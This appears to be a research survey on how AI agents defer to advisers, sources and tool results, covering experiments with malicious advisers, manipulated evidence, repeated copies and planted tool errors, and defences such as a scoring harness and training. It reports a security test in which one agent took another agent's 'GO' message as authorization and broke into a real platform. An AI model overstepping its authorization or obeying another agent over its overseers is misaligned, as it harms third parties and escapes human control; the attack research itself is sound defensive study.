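In *Under the Influence*, which Sasha Robinson and three co-authors revised in October 2026, agents had to make choices rather than rate products, while an outside adviser sent them suggestions. The agents ran on six models from 2026: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8.

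They faced three kinds of task:

- In web navigation, the agent followed links between websites to find a safe download of a video game. The researchers had copied the pages from real sites, some of which carried viruses or scams.
- In online commerce, it chose among four listings for the same kind of item, such as a car or a phone. One was a scam that the marketplace had later taken down.
- In code merging, it chose one of four proposed changes to a program. Only one properly fixed a security flaw.

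The adviser was another model, GPT-5, which was given everything the agent saw, plus the correct answer. It was told to steer the agent toward that answer in one condition and away from it in the other. The agent knew only that the suggestions came from an external adviser. In one purchase, the good adviser warned that a 1969 convertible was priced suspiciously far below the market. The malicious adviser praised the same car as rust-free and long-owned, and urged the agent to pocket the savings.

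| Task | Number of tasks | Success without advice | With malicious advice | With good advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web navigation | 4 | 79.2% | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Online commerce | 10 | 67.8% | 21.7% | 91.7% |
| Code merging | 10 | 66.7% | 40.8% | 98.3% |
| Average | | 71.2% | 30.6% | 91.1% |

Malicious advice lowered success by 40.6 percentage points on average, and good advice raised it by 19.9. With a malicious adviser, the agents succeeded at shopping slightly less often than the 25% expected from picking a listing at random. Models that did well without advice were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice.

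The number of tasks is small, especially in web navigation, where Claude Opus 4.8's fall from 75% to zero is a difference of three tasks out of four. The 60 purchase attempts are also not independent, because six models attempted the same ten purchases and one unusually persuasive scam could fool all six. The average effect is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the rankings of individual models could easily change with more tasks.

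The researchers then asked the agents to score the adviser's recommended action from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (best advances the goal). Malicious recommendations averaged −0.473 and good ones 0.537, and all six models could tell the two apart. The agents could therefore often recognize harmful advice when asked to score it, but they commonly followed it without that prompt. The researchers conclude that the agents fail because they trust the adviser too readily, not because they can't judge the advice.

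That conclusion seems broadly right, but the scores are averages, so they do not show how often an agent gave an action a negative score and then took it. Claude Opus 4.8 gave malicious recommendations an average score of only −0.165, so it may have misjudged the advice in some of its failures.

The study also differs from the experiment with 16 speakers because it measures deference to advice in general, not whether agents discount advice from an adviser with a stake. The agents did not know what the adviser wanted, and the researchers did not compare the same suggestion from advisers with and without a stake.

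### A harness that scores the advice

To fix the problem, the researchers built what they call a vigilance harness, software around the model that controls what it sees and combines its answers. It sends the model three separate queries, so that the adviser's persuasive text cannot affect the agent's own judgment of what to do. For each decision, it works as follows:

1. The first query reads the advice and extracts only the action it recommends, such as "buy listing C".
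2. The second query sees that action but not the advice, and gives it a score *v* between −1 and 1.
3. The third query sees neither the advice nor the score, and chooses the action that the agent would take on its own.
4. The harness converts the score into two likelihoods. The likelihood of seeing it from a benevolent adviser is (1 + *v*)/2, and from a malicious one it is 1 minus that figure.
5. Bayes' rule combines these likelihoods with the current trust in the adviser, λ, which starts at 0.5. The harness then moves λ part of the way toward the result, by a fraction equal to half the size of *v*.
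6. If the recommended action differs from the agent's own choice, the harness takes whichever has the greater weight. The recommended action has weight λ. The agent's own choice has weight τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds without help.

Suppose the agent would buy listing A, the adviser recommends C, and the second query gives C a score of −0.5. The likelihoods are 0.25 and 0.75, so Bayes' rule lowers the trust from 0.5 to 0.25. The harness moves the trust a quarter of the way to that value, to 0.44. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time on its own, it keeps its own choice, A.

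The table compares the harness with a simpler remedy, a sentence in the agent's instructions saying that the recommendation may be helpful or manipulative and that the agent should follow it only if the agent believes it is correct.

| | No remedy | Warning sentence | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with malicious advice | 30.6% | 48.7% | 66.9% |
| Success with good advice | 91.1% | 75.5% | 73.9% |

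The harness recovers most of the loss from malicious advice but gives up most of the benefit of good advice. The agents succeeded 71.2% of the time with no adviser. A good adviser raised that by 20 percentage points without the harness, but by less than three with it. *Under the Influence* describes the harness as largely retaining the benefit, but these figures don't support that.

This follows from the equations. When the agent makes only one decision, as in shopping and code merging, λ cannot rise above 0.75, even if the recommended action gets a perfect score. With τ at 0.70, the harness follows advice that differs from the agent's own choice only if the score is above about 0.89. Even a decent score of 0.5 raises λ to just 0.56, so the agent ignores the recommendation. In these tasks, the harness protects the agent mainly by making it disregard its adviser.

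The agent would follow advice more often if τ were lower. The researchers tried 0.5, at which the harness follows any recommendation with a positive score in a single decision. Averaged over shopping and code merging, lowering τ from the agent's own success rate to 0.5 reduced success with malicious advice from 65% to 57% and raised success with good advice from 78% to 97%. By that measure, the lower setting is better unless at least 70% of advisers are malicious. In web navigation, the lower setting was worse with both kinds of adviser, probably because the agents gave even good links scores close to zero.

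The harness depends on accurate scores. In an additional test on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the models were worse at recognizing bad moves, and the warning sentence worked better than the harness. The harness also uses more tokens, although its scores let an operator see why the agent rejected advice.

### Training on manipulated evidence

Another approach is to change the model itself. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to protect the person they act for. The training covered keeping that person's secrets in negotiations and making decisions, such as choosing an investment, a restaurant or an insurance policy, when some of the evidence was manipulative.

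In each decision, the agent had a user with stated needs, three options, and a mixed set of short evidence items. Two to five items were clean, meaning the user had authorized the agent to rely on them. Another two to five were manipulated and recommended a wrong option, using tactics such as fake reviews, sponsored rankings, promises of guaranteed returns or claims that the offer was about to end. The right option followed from the user's needs and the clean evidence alone. As a check, two other models had to reach it independently without seeing the manipulated items.

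The agent did not see which items were clean. The researchers had removed all source names and labels and shuffled the items, and used the labels only to calculate the reward. During training, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt. The training method then adjusted the model toward the answers that scored above the average of the eight. The reward was:

reward = −1 + 1.5 × *D* + 0.5 × *F*

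*D* is 1 if the agent chose the right option and 0 otherwise. *F* is a separate judge model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the clean evidence supports each reason the agent gave. A right choice earns 1 if its reasons are fully supported and 0.5 if they are unsupported, while a wrong choice earns −0.5 at best. The agent therefore gets less reward if it reaches the right answer by repeating a fake review.

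| Model | Right choices before | After | Support for reasons before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.7% | 65.7% | 62.0% | 90.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 98.6% |
| Marin-8B | 51.6% | 80.5% | 46.3% | 95.4% |

Training improved both measures in all three models. Some of the gain in support came from the trained models giving fewer reasons, with 15% to 23% of their answers containing only one. But the gain remained when Huang and colleagues looked only at right choices. For Qwen3-4B, a prompt that told the model to act loyally and reason step by step produced more right choices (73.2%) than training did. The much larger Claude Opus 4.8 made the right choice 87.9% of the time with no special training or prompt.

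The main remaining error is what the researchers call decision drift. The agent stops relying on fabricated claims and cites genuine evidence, but the evidence does not establish that its choice is right. Llama-3.1-8B's reasons had 98.6% support, yet nearly three in ten of its choices were wrong. The reward partly explains this, because *F* checks each reason separately, not whether the reasons together justify the choice. In the heater purchase, an agent with this fault might correctly quote the issuer's register, but for a different model of heater.

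*Loyal Agents* does not show that models can learn to discount interested parties. Because the source names were removed, the agent had to recognize manipulation from the text alone. It may have learned that phrases such as "guaranteed return" are a bad sign. That is useful, but it would not help with a supplier that calmly states that its certificate is valid. The test and training questions also used the same kinds of manipulation, so the results do not show how the trained models would handle a new tactic.

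### Why models do worse in realistic settings

The models discounted advice sensibly when the prompt specified exactly who would earn what, but they did poorly with adverts and persuasive advisers. Besides the measurement problems already mentioned, there are at least three possible reasons, and each would need a different remedy.

Wu and colleagues favor distraction as the explanation for the advert results. Sponsor messages contain jokes, discount codes and product details, which may distract a model from the speaker's motives. They found that the product ratings fitted the rational model better for the shortest quarter of the messages than for the longest. For GPT-4o under one prompt, the correlation was 0.386 for short messages and about zero for long ones. But six of the 24 correlations in this comparison are zero to 14 decimal places. Real ratings are unlikely to produce that, so the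 fitting may have failed in those cases. Short and long adverts may also differ in other ways, such as the kind of product.

Distraction also can't explain much of the shopping agents' 46-point drop under malicious advice. They had just four listings and one suggestion to read, and their instructions mentioned the adviser.

Models may also read other people's motives too charitably. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave models a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never happened. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. The models then rated, on a six-point scale, how far the doctor acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to harm the colleague.

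When the doctor reported the fraud, Gemma 4 12B rated his self-interest about one point lower than people did, and his concern for others about one point higher. It also rated his wish to harm lower than people did. Four recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, differed from people in the same directions on all three motives.

Low ratings might reflect only a model's tendency to avoid unkind statements. Wu and Shi tested this with linear probes, simple statistical tools that look for a particular pattern in a model's internal activity. They trained the probes on short texts that stated a person's motive, then applied them to Gemma just before it gave its rating. For self-interest and the wish to harm, the internal signal was about as weak as the rating, so this tendency did not seem to explain the low ratings. For duty and concern for others, the rating was well above the internal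 signal.

A related test suggests that a model would be more likely to suspect a person's motives if told that he held a grudge. The test used a similar story about an insurance employee who learns that colleagues misled customers. When people explained his behavior in their own words, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues, depending on what he did. At most 1% of Gemma's answers did. That share rose to between 55% and 93% after the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, while adding a sentence about moving an armchair had little effect.

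This fits the results on advice well. The experiment with 16 speakers gave the models a reason for suspicion by stating the bonus, and the advert experiment did so with an extra sentence that mentioned incentives. But the fit is only suggestive, because Wu and Shi asked about a character's motives, not whether to believe him, and the character was not trying to sell the model anything. The models were more charitable than people, but not necessarily wrong, since there is no fact about why a fictional doctor reported fraud.

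Charity can't fully explain the shopping agents' failures, either. An agent that could see a listing was a bad buy could have refused it without considering the adviser's motives. The warning sentence in *Under the Influence* gave the agents a reason for suspicion and recovered 18 of the 41 points lost to malicious advice. In code merging, it recovered less than one point. The warning said only that the advice might be manipulative, and telling the agents that the adviser earned a commission might have worked better. Still, a lack of suspicion seems to explain some of the failures in shopping and browsing, but few of those in code merging.

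The remaining possibility is that models have the relevant knowledge but apply it only when something prompts them to. The negative scores for malicious recommendations are the best evidence for this. *Under the Influence* also describes a July 2026 security test in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real systems without authorization. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorization and ran the code.

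Robinson and the co-authors suspect, but did not test, that the cause is training on human feedback, which rewards models for satisfying whoever is talking to them. This could be tested by comparing models before and after that training. Wu and Shi tried a similar comparison with Gemma, but the version without the later training barely varied its ratings, so they could learn little from them. That version's internal signal for a wish to harm was no stronger than the finished model's, which does not support the idea that later training removed the model's suspicion.

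If the main problem is that agents don't use what they know, an operator can help a lot by making the agent judge each action before it reads the sales pitch. This works for a car listed at half the market price, because the price is a warning sign. It works less well for the heater supplier's certificate. Nothing in the email looks wrong, and an agent that scored the order without reading the email wouldn't know whether the certificate was valid. To judge that claim, the agent has to consider what kind of source it came from.

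## Whether models weigh source type, track record and shared origin

The supplier's email and the issuer's register entry are different types of source. An agent could also consider how often each source was right in the past, and whether two sources that agree got their information from the same place. Capable models can usually identify all three when asked, but they differ greatly in how much they use them. In nearly all the experiments on this, no source gains from being believed, so the results don't show whether models discount claims from interested parties.

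### Governments, newspapers and individuals

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of tables, each pair about a fictional person, building, product or other entity. The two tables disagreed on one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose between the values. Because the entities were fictional, no model could know the answer from training.

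The sources were fictional too. They included government agencies with names like "Civil Registry of" an invented town, local newspapers, private individuals and social media users. For each pair, the researchers measured the probability that a model gave to answer A, first without any sources and then with a source named above each table:

source preference = P(A, sources shown) − P(A, no sources shown)

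If a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the agency is 12 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all pairs and showed each pair in both orders, because models often favor whichever table comes first.

All 13 models preferred a value from any type of named source to one marked "No source available". Eleven of them ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual, and government agencies came first in the combined ranking. Models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Adding an option to say that the question had no answer changed little, since most models seldom chose it.

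The ranking resembles the one auditors use, but the prompt gave the models only a name, with no indication that the agency had checked anything or had been right before.

The ranking was also easy to overturn. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency against social media users in three arrangements and measured how far each arrangement moved the models' preference from a baseline of one agency against one user.

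| Arrangement | What supported the users' value | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, two tables | The same table twice, each time under a different user's name | 33.9 |
| Two users, one table | One table under both users' names | 6.2 |
| One user, two tables | The same table twice under the same user's name | 30.0 |

All the models switched to the social media side whenever the table appeared twice, even if one user had supplied both copies. They stayed with the government when two users shared a single table, so repeating the text had much more effect than adding a second user. A supplier could exploit such a model by pasting its claim into an email twice.

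An instruction to assess each source's credibility and not be influenced by simple repetition weakened the effect, but most models still did not return to their original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then tried training. They kept an unchanged copy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, as a teacher and trained a second copy, the student, to match the teacher's answer probabilities:

loss = 0.2 × (gap from the teacher when neither model sees a repeated table) + 0.8 × (gap when only the student sees one)

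Training used newspapers and private individuals as sources, and the test used government agencies and social media users. With a credibility prompt added, the shift caused by repeating an unsourced claim against a government agency fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. This is a good result for a small model, but the training taught it to ignore a repeated table, which is easier than working out whether two differently worded reports share an origin.

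All 13 models are from 2024 or 2025 and had to answer without reasoning in writing first. Newer models that reason before answering might be less swayed by repetition.

### When the name outweighs the content

Real sources have reputations that models absorb in training. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models on news about 3,855 events. For each event, a model chose among three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but not the articles, the models' choices shifted with the names. Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and often chose a right-leaning article when it carried one of those outlets' names.

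Telling models not to favor any outlet did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it. Asking models which outlets they trust did not reliably reveal their preferences, because some models' stated rankings differed considerably from those their choices implied.

Some of these preferences are sensible. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for papers on health but only 19% for papers on computer vision. But the preferences also depend on how the source's name is written. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check to other sources 80% of the time under its full name and 53% under its X handle. Khan and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by imitating a trusted source's name.

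*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The study covered 12 models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, and 4,822 requests with specific requirements, such as a color and a maximum price. Another model judged which requirements each search result met, without seeing which site it came from. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list.

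Every model preferred some sites and avoided others. All 12 preferred Walmart, and half avoided Expedia. To see whether this could harm the user, Song and colleagues looked at cases where one result met one requirement fewer than the other and the agent chose exactly one of the two. The agents typically chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from an avoided site. When the sites were reversed, they did so 2% of the time. The figure was 19% when the model had no clear preference about either site.

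The researchers also swapped the site names while keeping the titles and descriptions the same, because results from different sites can differ in ways that the list of requirements misses. GPT-5.6-Luna chose a product 27 points more often under a preferred site's name than under an avoided one, and Llama-4-Maverick did so 65 points more often. All 12 models showed an effect in the same direction for products, hotels and papers.

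One reason is that agents use the name to infer missing details. When a product description left out the price, some agents reasoned that a preferred shop usually has low prices. Adding the same price to both descriptions reduced the preferred shop's share of choices by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested. Telling agents that the web address had nothing to do with the price barely changed their choices. Telling them that the other shop was usually cheap did reduce the preference, but only by giving them a different assumption to rely on.

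Khan and colleagues saw something similar with Amazon sellers. When they told GPT-4.1-Nano to prioritize price, it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. Models seem to respond better to instructions about what to look for than to instructions about what to ignore. So an operator would do better to tell a purchasing agent to look up the certificate number in the issuer's register than to tell it not to be swayed by well-known brands.

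Song and colleagues also showed how a preference for a name can arise. They trained models to choose the better of two products and put the name of an invented shop on the better one in 80% of the training pairs. The models then chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time even when both products met the requirements equally well. When the shop had the better product in only 20% of the training pairs, they chose it 25% to 29% of the time. A model's preference for a site can therefore reflect a track record learned in training, which the user can't inspect.

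The researchers varied which shop's name the agent saw, but every shop in these experiments profits from a sale. The agents' preferences therefore don't show that they trust a shop less because it profits from the sale.

### Recognizing a good track record and using it

A prompt can also state a source's track record. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, wrote 500 fictional scenarios to test whether models that recognize a better track record also act on it. In one scenario, a trusted record gives a binder's location at 10:00. Two observers later disagree about whether it is in the upper or the lower cabinet. In eight earlier checked cases, one observer was right seven times and the other four.

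The model answers two questions in separate conversations, so that its first answer can't influence its second. One is which observer had the better record. The other is which location the evidence supports. The researchers then swap the two track records, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how the choice of location moves:

swap effect = P(choose B, B's observer has the better record) − P(choose B, A's observer has the better record)

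An effect of 100 points means the model always sides with the observer who has the better record, and 0 means the swap makes no overall difference.

A second test varies whether the reports are independent, drawing them either from two separate original records, such as two photographs, or from a single one. The table gives results for the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column shows accuracy after the researchers added a trusted record of where the binder was at the time in question.

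| Model | Identifies the better track record | Effect of swapping track records | Effect of independence | Accuracy with a trusted record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 0.7 | 100.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 26.9 | 99.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 70.2 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 99.7% |
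| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 8.7 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | 100.0% |

Eight models almost always identified the observer with the better record, but the effect of that record on their choices ranged from none to fully determining them. The other five, all smaller open-weight models, identified the better record less often, and the two smallest often failed to answer in the required format.

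When Zhang and colleagues looked only at scenarios in which GPT-5.4 had correctly identified the better observer both before and after the swap, the effect was still 6.3 points, so misreading the track records doesn't explain the gap. Similarly, the agents that could score malicious advice as harmful still commonly followed it.

A simple calculation suggests that track records should matter a great deal here. On a question with two possible answers, an observer who is right four times in eight is no better than a coin toss, while a report from one who is right seven times in eight has a likelihood ratio of 7, which raises a 50% probability to 88%. A model that reasoned this way would change its choice after every swap, as GPT-6 Sol did. But the reports in this test gave only part of the binder's reference number, so a model could reasonably doubt that either report was about the right binder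 and rely on the 10:00 record instead. Zhang and colleagues set no correct answer for this question, so a low score is not necessarily an error.

The last column suggests that most capable models will follow a decisive record once they have it, which is encouraging for the heater purchase. But the models were told that the record was trustworthy and current, whereas a purchasing agent has to find the register and judge that for itself. Following a record is also a mistake when the record is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports that models checking whether cited documents were still in force did nearly as well as a simple lookup when the publisher's record was correct. When the researchers deleted entries showing that some documents had been replaced, the models caught fewer outdated citations to those documents than when they had only the texts.

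### Several reports from one origin

The test's design explains why GPT-6 Sol scored only 0.7 points for independence, so the low figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignores shared origin. The test also varied whether the observers had good or poor track records, and that alone moved the model's choices by 94.3 points. The model had only two values to choose from, so at most 5.7 points remained for independence.

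Zhang and colleagues also ran a control in which messengers only pass on what an original record shows. The researchers first repeated a report, then had a second messenger relay the same record, and finally gave the second messenger a separate record. Only the last step adds evidence. The table shows the change in the model's choices at each step, in percentage points. The researchers did not report this control for Kimi-K2.6.

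| Model | Report repeated | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the ideal, since it hardly reacted to the first two steps, which added no evidence, and reacted strongly to the third, which added a separate record. GPT-6 Sol also reacted clearly to the separate record, but repeating a report moved its choices 23 points away from the claim. For Claude Opus 4.7, the first two steps together had about as much effect as the third.

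These scenarios specify which record each messenger is relaying, but a reseller's page doesn't mention that its text came from the supplier. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested four models with and without such information. They gave the models 80 false claims about invented people, each supported by one or three news reports. The three reports were identical or differently worded, and each came from a different invented outlet. In one version, they added a note that the identical reports were all reprints of one wire story and counted as one source.

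| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies with the note | Three different wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

The figures show how often each model accepted the false claims. The two small models treated copies as confirmation, and the note had no effect on them. Copies affected Gemini 2.5 Pro much less, and its rise from 64% to 76% could be due to chance. However, it accepted every claim when the reports were worded differently. A reseller that paraphrases the supplier may therefore be more persuasive than one that copies it. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) also found that paraphrased repeats of the same evidence can sway a model's answers.

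Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. Three reprints of one story provide as much evidence as one report, so the model should have accepted about 64% of the claims, as it did with a single report. Instead it rejected all of them, and it also rejected true claims about invented people. It seems to have treated the note as a warning that the story was false. An agent that reacted this way to a note saying "this page repeats the supplier's text" might reject a supplier with a valid certificate.

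Real copies are common and hard to detect. Metales and colleagues used software that looks for overlapping text and found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles were near-copies of another outlet's article. The software detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the copies that a language model had reworded. Another test checks whether a report contains names and figures missing from an earlier one. It detected 81% to 91% of the reworded copies, but only 17% of the articles that journalists had written from the same source as an earlier article, because journalists usually add their own details.

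Filtering out copied reports helped even when detection was imperfect. In a stream of 15,084 real articles into which the researchers had inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false ones when given every report. When given only one report from each group of detected copies, it accepted 9% if the copies were verbatim, 14% if a model had reworded them and 34% if the rewrites also contained invented details. The filter lowered phi4's acceptance of true claims by only 2.4 points. It doesn't protect against sources that agree on a false story without copying each other, which two resellers working with the same supplier could easily do.

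Models can also miss a shared origin even when they have the information to recognize it. In medicine, one clinical trial often leads to several papers. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, asked GPT-5.5 which of two papers came from a different trial than the original one. It was right in all ten attempts for each of three medical claims. When asked in separate conversations to assess the evidence for the same claims, it marked a second paper from the original trial as independent corroboration in all 15 attempts, although it handled exact duplicates correctly.

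When Krishna and colleagues added trial identifiers and told GPT-5.5 to combine papers by trial, it stopped making the mistake on two further claims and still gave credit to the independent trials. Two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, kept making it every time. The main result comes from repeated tests of only three claims, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

Adding more agents doesn't necessarily help, because agents that have all read the same supplier's brochure amount to one source. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports that several agents reading the same feed still accepted rumors more than half the time after a majority vote. The same was true when a judge model with access to the original material reviewed the question.

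### Telling a model how to weigh the evidence

If models recognize what matters but don't use it, an operator might remind them. Zhang and colleagues tried this with three Qwen models by adding text just before the final question. One version restated the relevant facts in prose, and another listed the same facts by source in a ledger. A third added to the ledger a general instruction to consider each source's track record, the quality and independence of the evidence and the time of events, and not to treat repeated reports from the same evidence as independent corroboration. A control version added irrelevant text of similar length.

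The table shows results for the two larger models, in percentage points, over all 500 scenarios.

| Added text | Track-record swap, Qwen3.5-27B | Track-record swap, Qwen3.6-27B | Separate record, Qwen3.5-27B | Separate record, Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 | 59.4 | 28.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.2 | 0.8 | 65.6 | 42.6 |
| Facts in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 | 44.8 | 14.8 |
| Facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 | 54.2 | 25.4 |
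| Ledger and rule | 64.4 | 65.0 | 73.4 | 44.8 |

The rule greatly changed how the models used track records. Restating the facts helped somewhat, and arranging them in a ledger added little. Accuracy with a trusted record stayed at 100% throughout.

The results for shared origin are weaker. Restating the facts made both models respond less to a separate record, and adding the rule reversed this. But irrelevant text alone raised Qwen3.6-27B's response from 28.6 to 42.6 points, close to the 44.8 points with the ledger and the rule, so the rule may have contributed little for that model. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B hardly used track records under any condition, but the rule raised its response to a separate record from 36.2 to 58.2 points.

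A rule can also be too blunt. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested the common instruction to count each source only once. In their scenarios, two sources each produce three reports about a question with two possible answers, and each report is right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how strongly the errors in one source's reports were correlated, and the prompt gave the model all the figures needed to calculate the exact answer. The table shows how much three agreeing reports from one source are worth, and the resulting belief for someone who started at 50%.

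| Correlation between one source's errors | Three agreeing reports are worth | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unrelated) | 3.0 independent reports | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 (copies) | 1.0 | 65% |

Counting each source once is correct only when the reports are copies. When the errors were unrelated, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost perfect answers without an instruction to count this way. With the instruction, both followed the rule in all 744 scenarios and were typically off by about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna mostly failed to follow the rule but gave slightly better answers with the instruction than without it. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the instruction made answers worse when errors were unrelated and better when the reports were copies. Operators therefore can't tell whether such an instruction improves answers by checking whether the model follows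 it.

A purchasing agent rarely knows how correlated its sources' errors are. If the sources have no stake in the purchase, counting too few of them as independent may be as bad as counting too many. But a supplier can easily produce more copies of its own claim, so an agent that overcounts is easy to mislead. The rule is therefore a reasonable default for evidence traceable to the supplier, such as resellers' pages. It would be a poor default for tests of several heaters that the issuer's own inspector picked from a warehouse, because each report contains new information even though they all come from one source.

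### Why an official name is not enough

A model that ranks government sources first will often handle the heater case correctly, because the register it favors is independent of the supplier. But it would also favor the register of suppliers' own declarations if that had an equally official name. The models in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues preferred invented agencies that existed only as names.

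An official body can also have a stake. If a ministry owns the company that makes the heaters, it gains from their sale. An agent that considered only the type of source would trust the ministry's praise for the heaters as much as an inspection report from an agency with nothing to gain.

A good track record doesn't rule out a motive to mislead. If a supplier told the truth about seven of its last eight small orders, when a lie would have gained it little, that record is weaker evidence of whether it will be honest about an order worth a hundred times as much. The observers in the scenarios by Zhang and colleagues made mistakes but had no stated reason to lie, so the results don't show whether models would distinguish a source's track record from its motive to mislead.

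None of these experiments varied whether a source had a stake while keeping everything else about it the same. The earlier experiment with 16 speakers varied the speaker's payment, but it compared people giving recommendations, not documents or registers. No published study appears to attribute the same document to a counterparty and to a registry. To separate trust in official names from discounting of interested parties, such a study would need at least four versions of the same certificate record: from the supplier, from a private laboratory with no stake, from a public body with no stake, and from a public body that earns a fee on each sale. If a model trusted both public bodies equally and the laboratory no more than the supplier, it would be responding to the official name, not the stake.

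## How far agents defer to tool results and supplied documents

In most of the experiments so far, the model had at least two sources to choose between. An agent at work often has a single tool result and can compare it only with what the model learned in training. Several research teams have planted errors in search results, other agents' reports and program output to see how agents respond. The agents in these tests have no reason to think anyone gains from the errors, so the tests measure context deference, not whether agents discount claims from interested parties. The tests still matter for the heater purchase because the supplier's claim also reaches the agent as a tool result.

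### Why models defer

Developers give models tools because a model's memory is incomplete and goes out of date. They also train models to base answers on the text in front of them so that they invent fewer facts. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* that this habit also makes a model easier to mislead with false text. They add that training tends to discourage models from challenging information, much as it encourages agreement with users, but they did not test this explanation.

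Common tests of tool use do little to correct agents' habit of deferring to tool results, because an agent that questioned every result would gain nothing on them. According to *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), these tests check whether an agent picks a suitable tool, calls it properly and finishes the task, and they largely assume that the tool's answer is right.

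Zhang, Wan and colleagues note in *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) that security researchers advise treating tool results as untrusted. That advice mostly concerns commands, such as an instruction on a web page to forward the user's email. A model that ignored every such command could still believe a false expiry date on a certificate, because a date is not a command.

Researchers first studied how models respond to false text without using agents. In 2024, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou introduced ClashEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model relies on incorrect text when its own answer was correct. It also measures how this reliance varies with the size of the error and the model's confidence in its own answer. Unlike a model that only reads a prompt, an agent chooses its own searches and can search again.

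### Errors planted in three tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools:

- With web search, agents answered 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the search results so that they gave a wrong answer. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible wrong answer was Olaf Scholz, who had held the post earlier. Other versions used an invented name, "Teslan Fengrave", or the answer to an unrelated question, "11".
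- With a sub-agent, a second agent that carries out part of a task and reports back, agents summarized papers and novels. They saw only the sub-agent's summaries, in which the researchers had replaced or added a claim. One false summary described the Transformer, the design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention.
- With a code executor, which runs programs that the agent writes, agents solved 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in the output by a fixed factor, and in half of the problems they also reversed the sign.

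The adoption rate is how often planted content that appeared in a tool return ended up in the agent's answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The override rate better measures overreliance, because an agent that doesn't know the answer has good reason to use the tool's.

| Tool | Planted error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
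|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | Invented name or extreme number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | Answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent | A main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent | A false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
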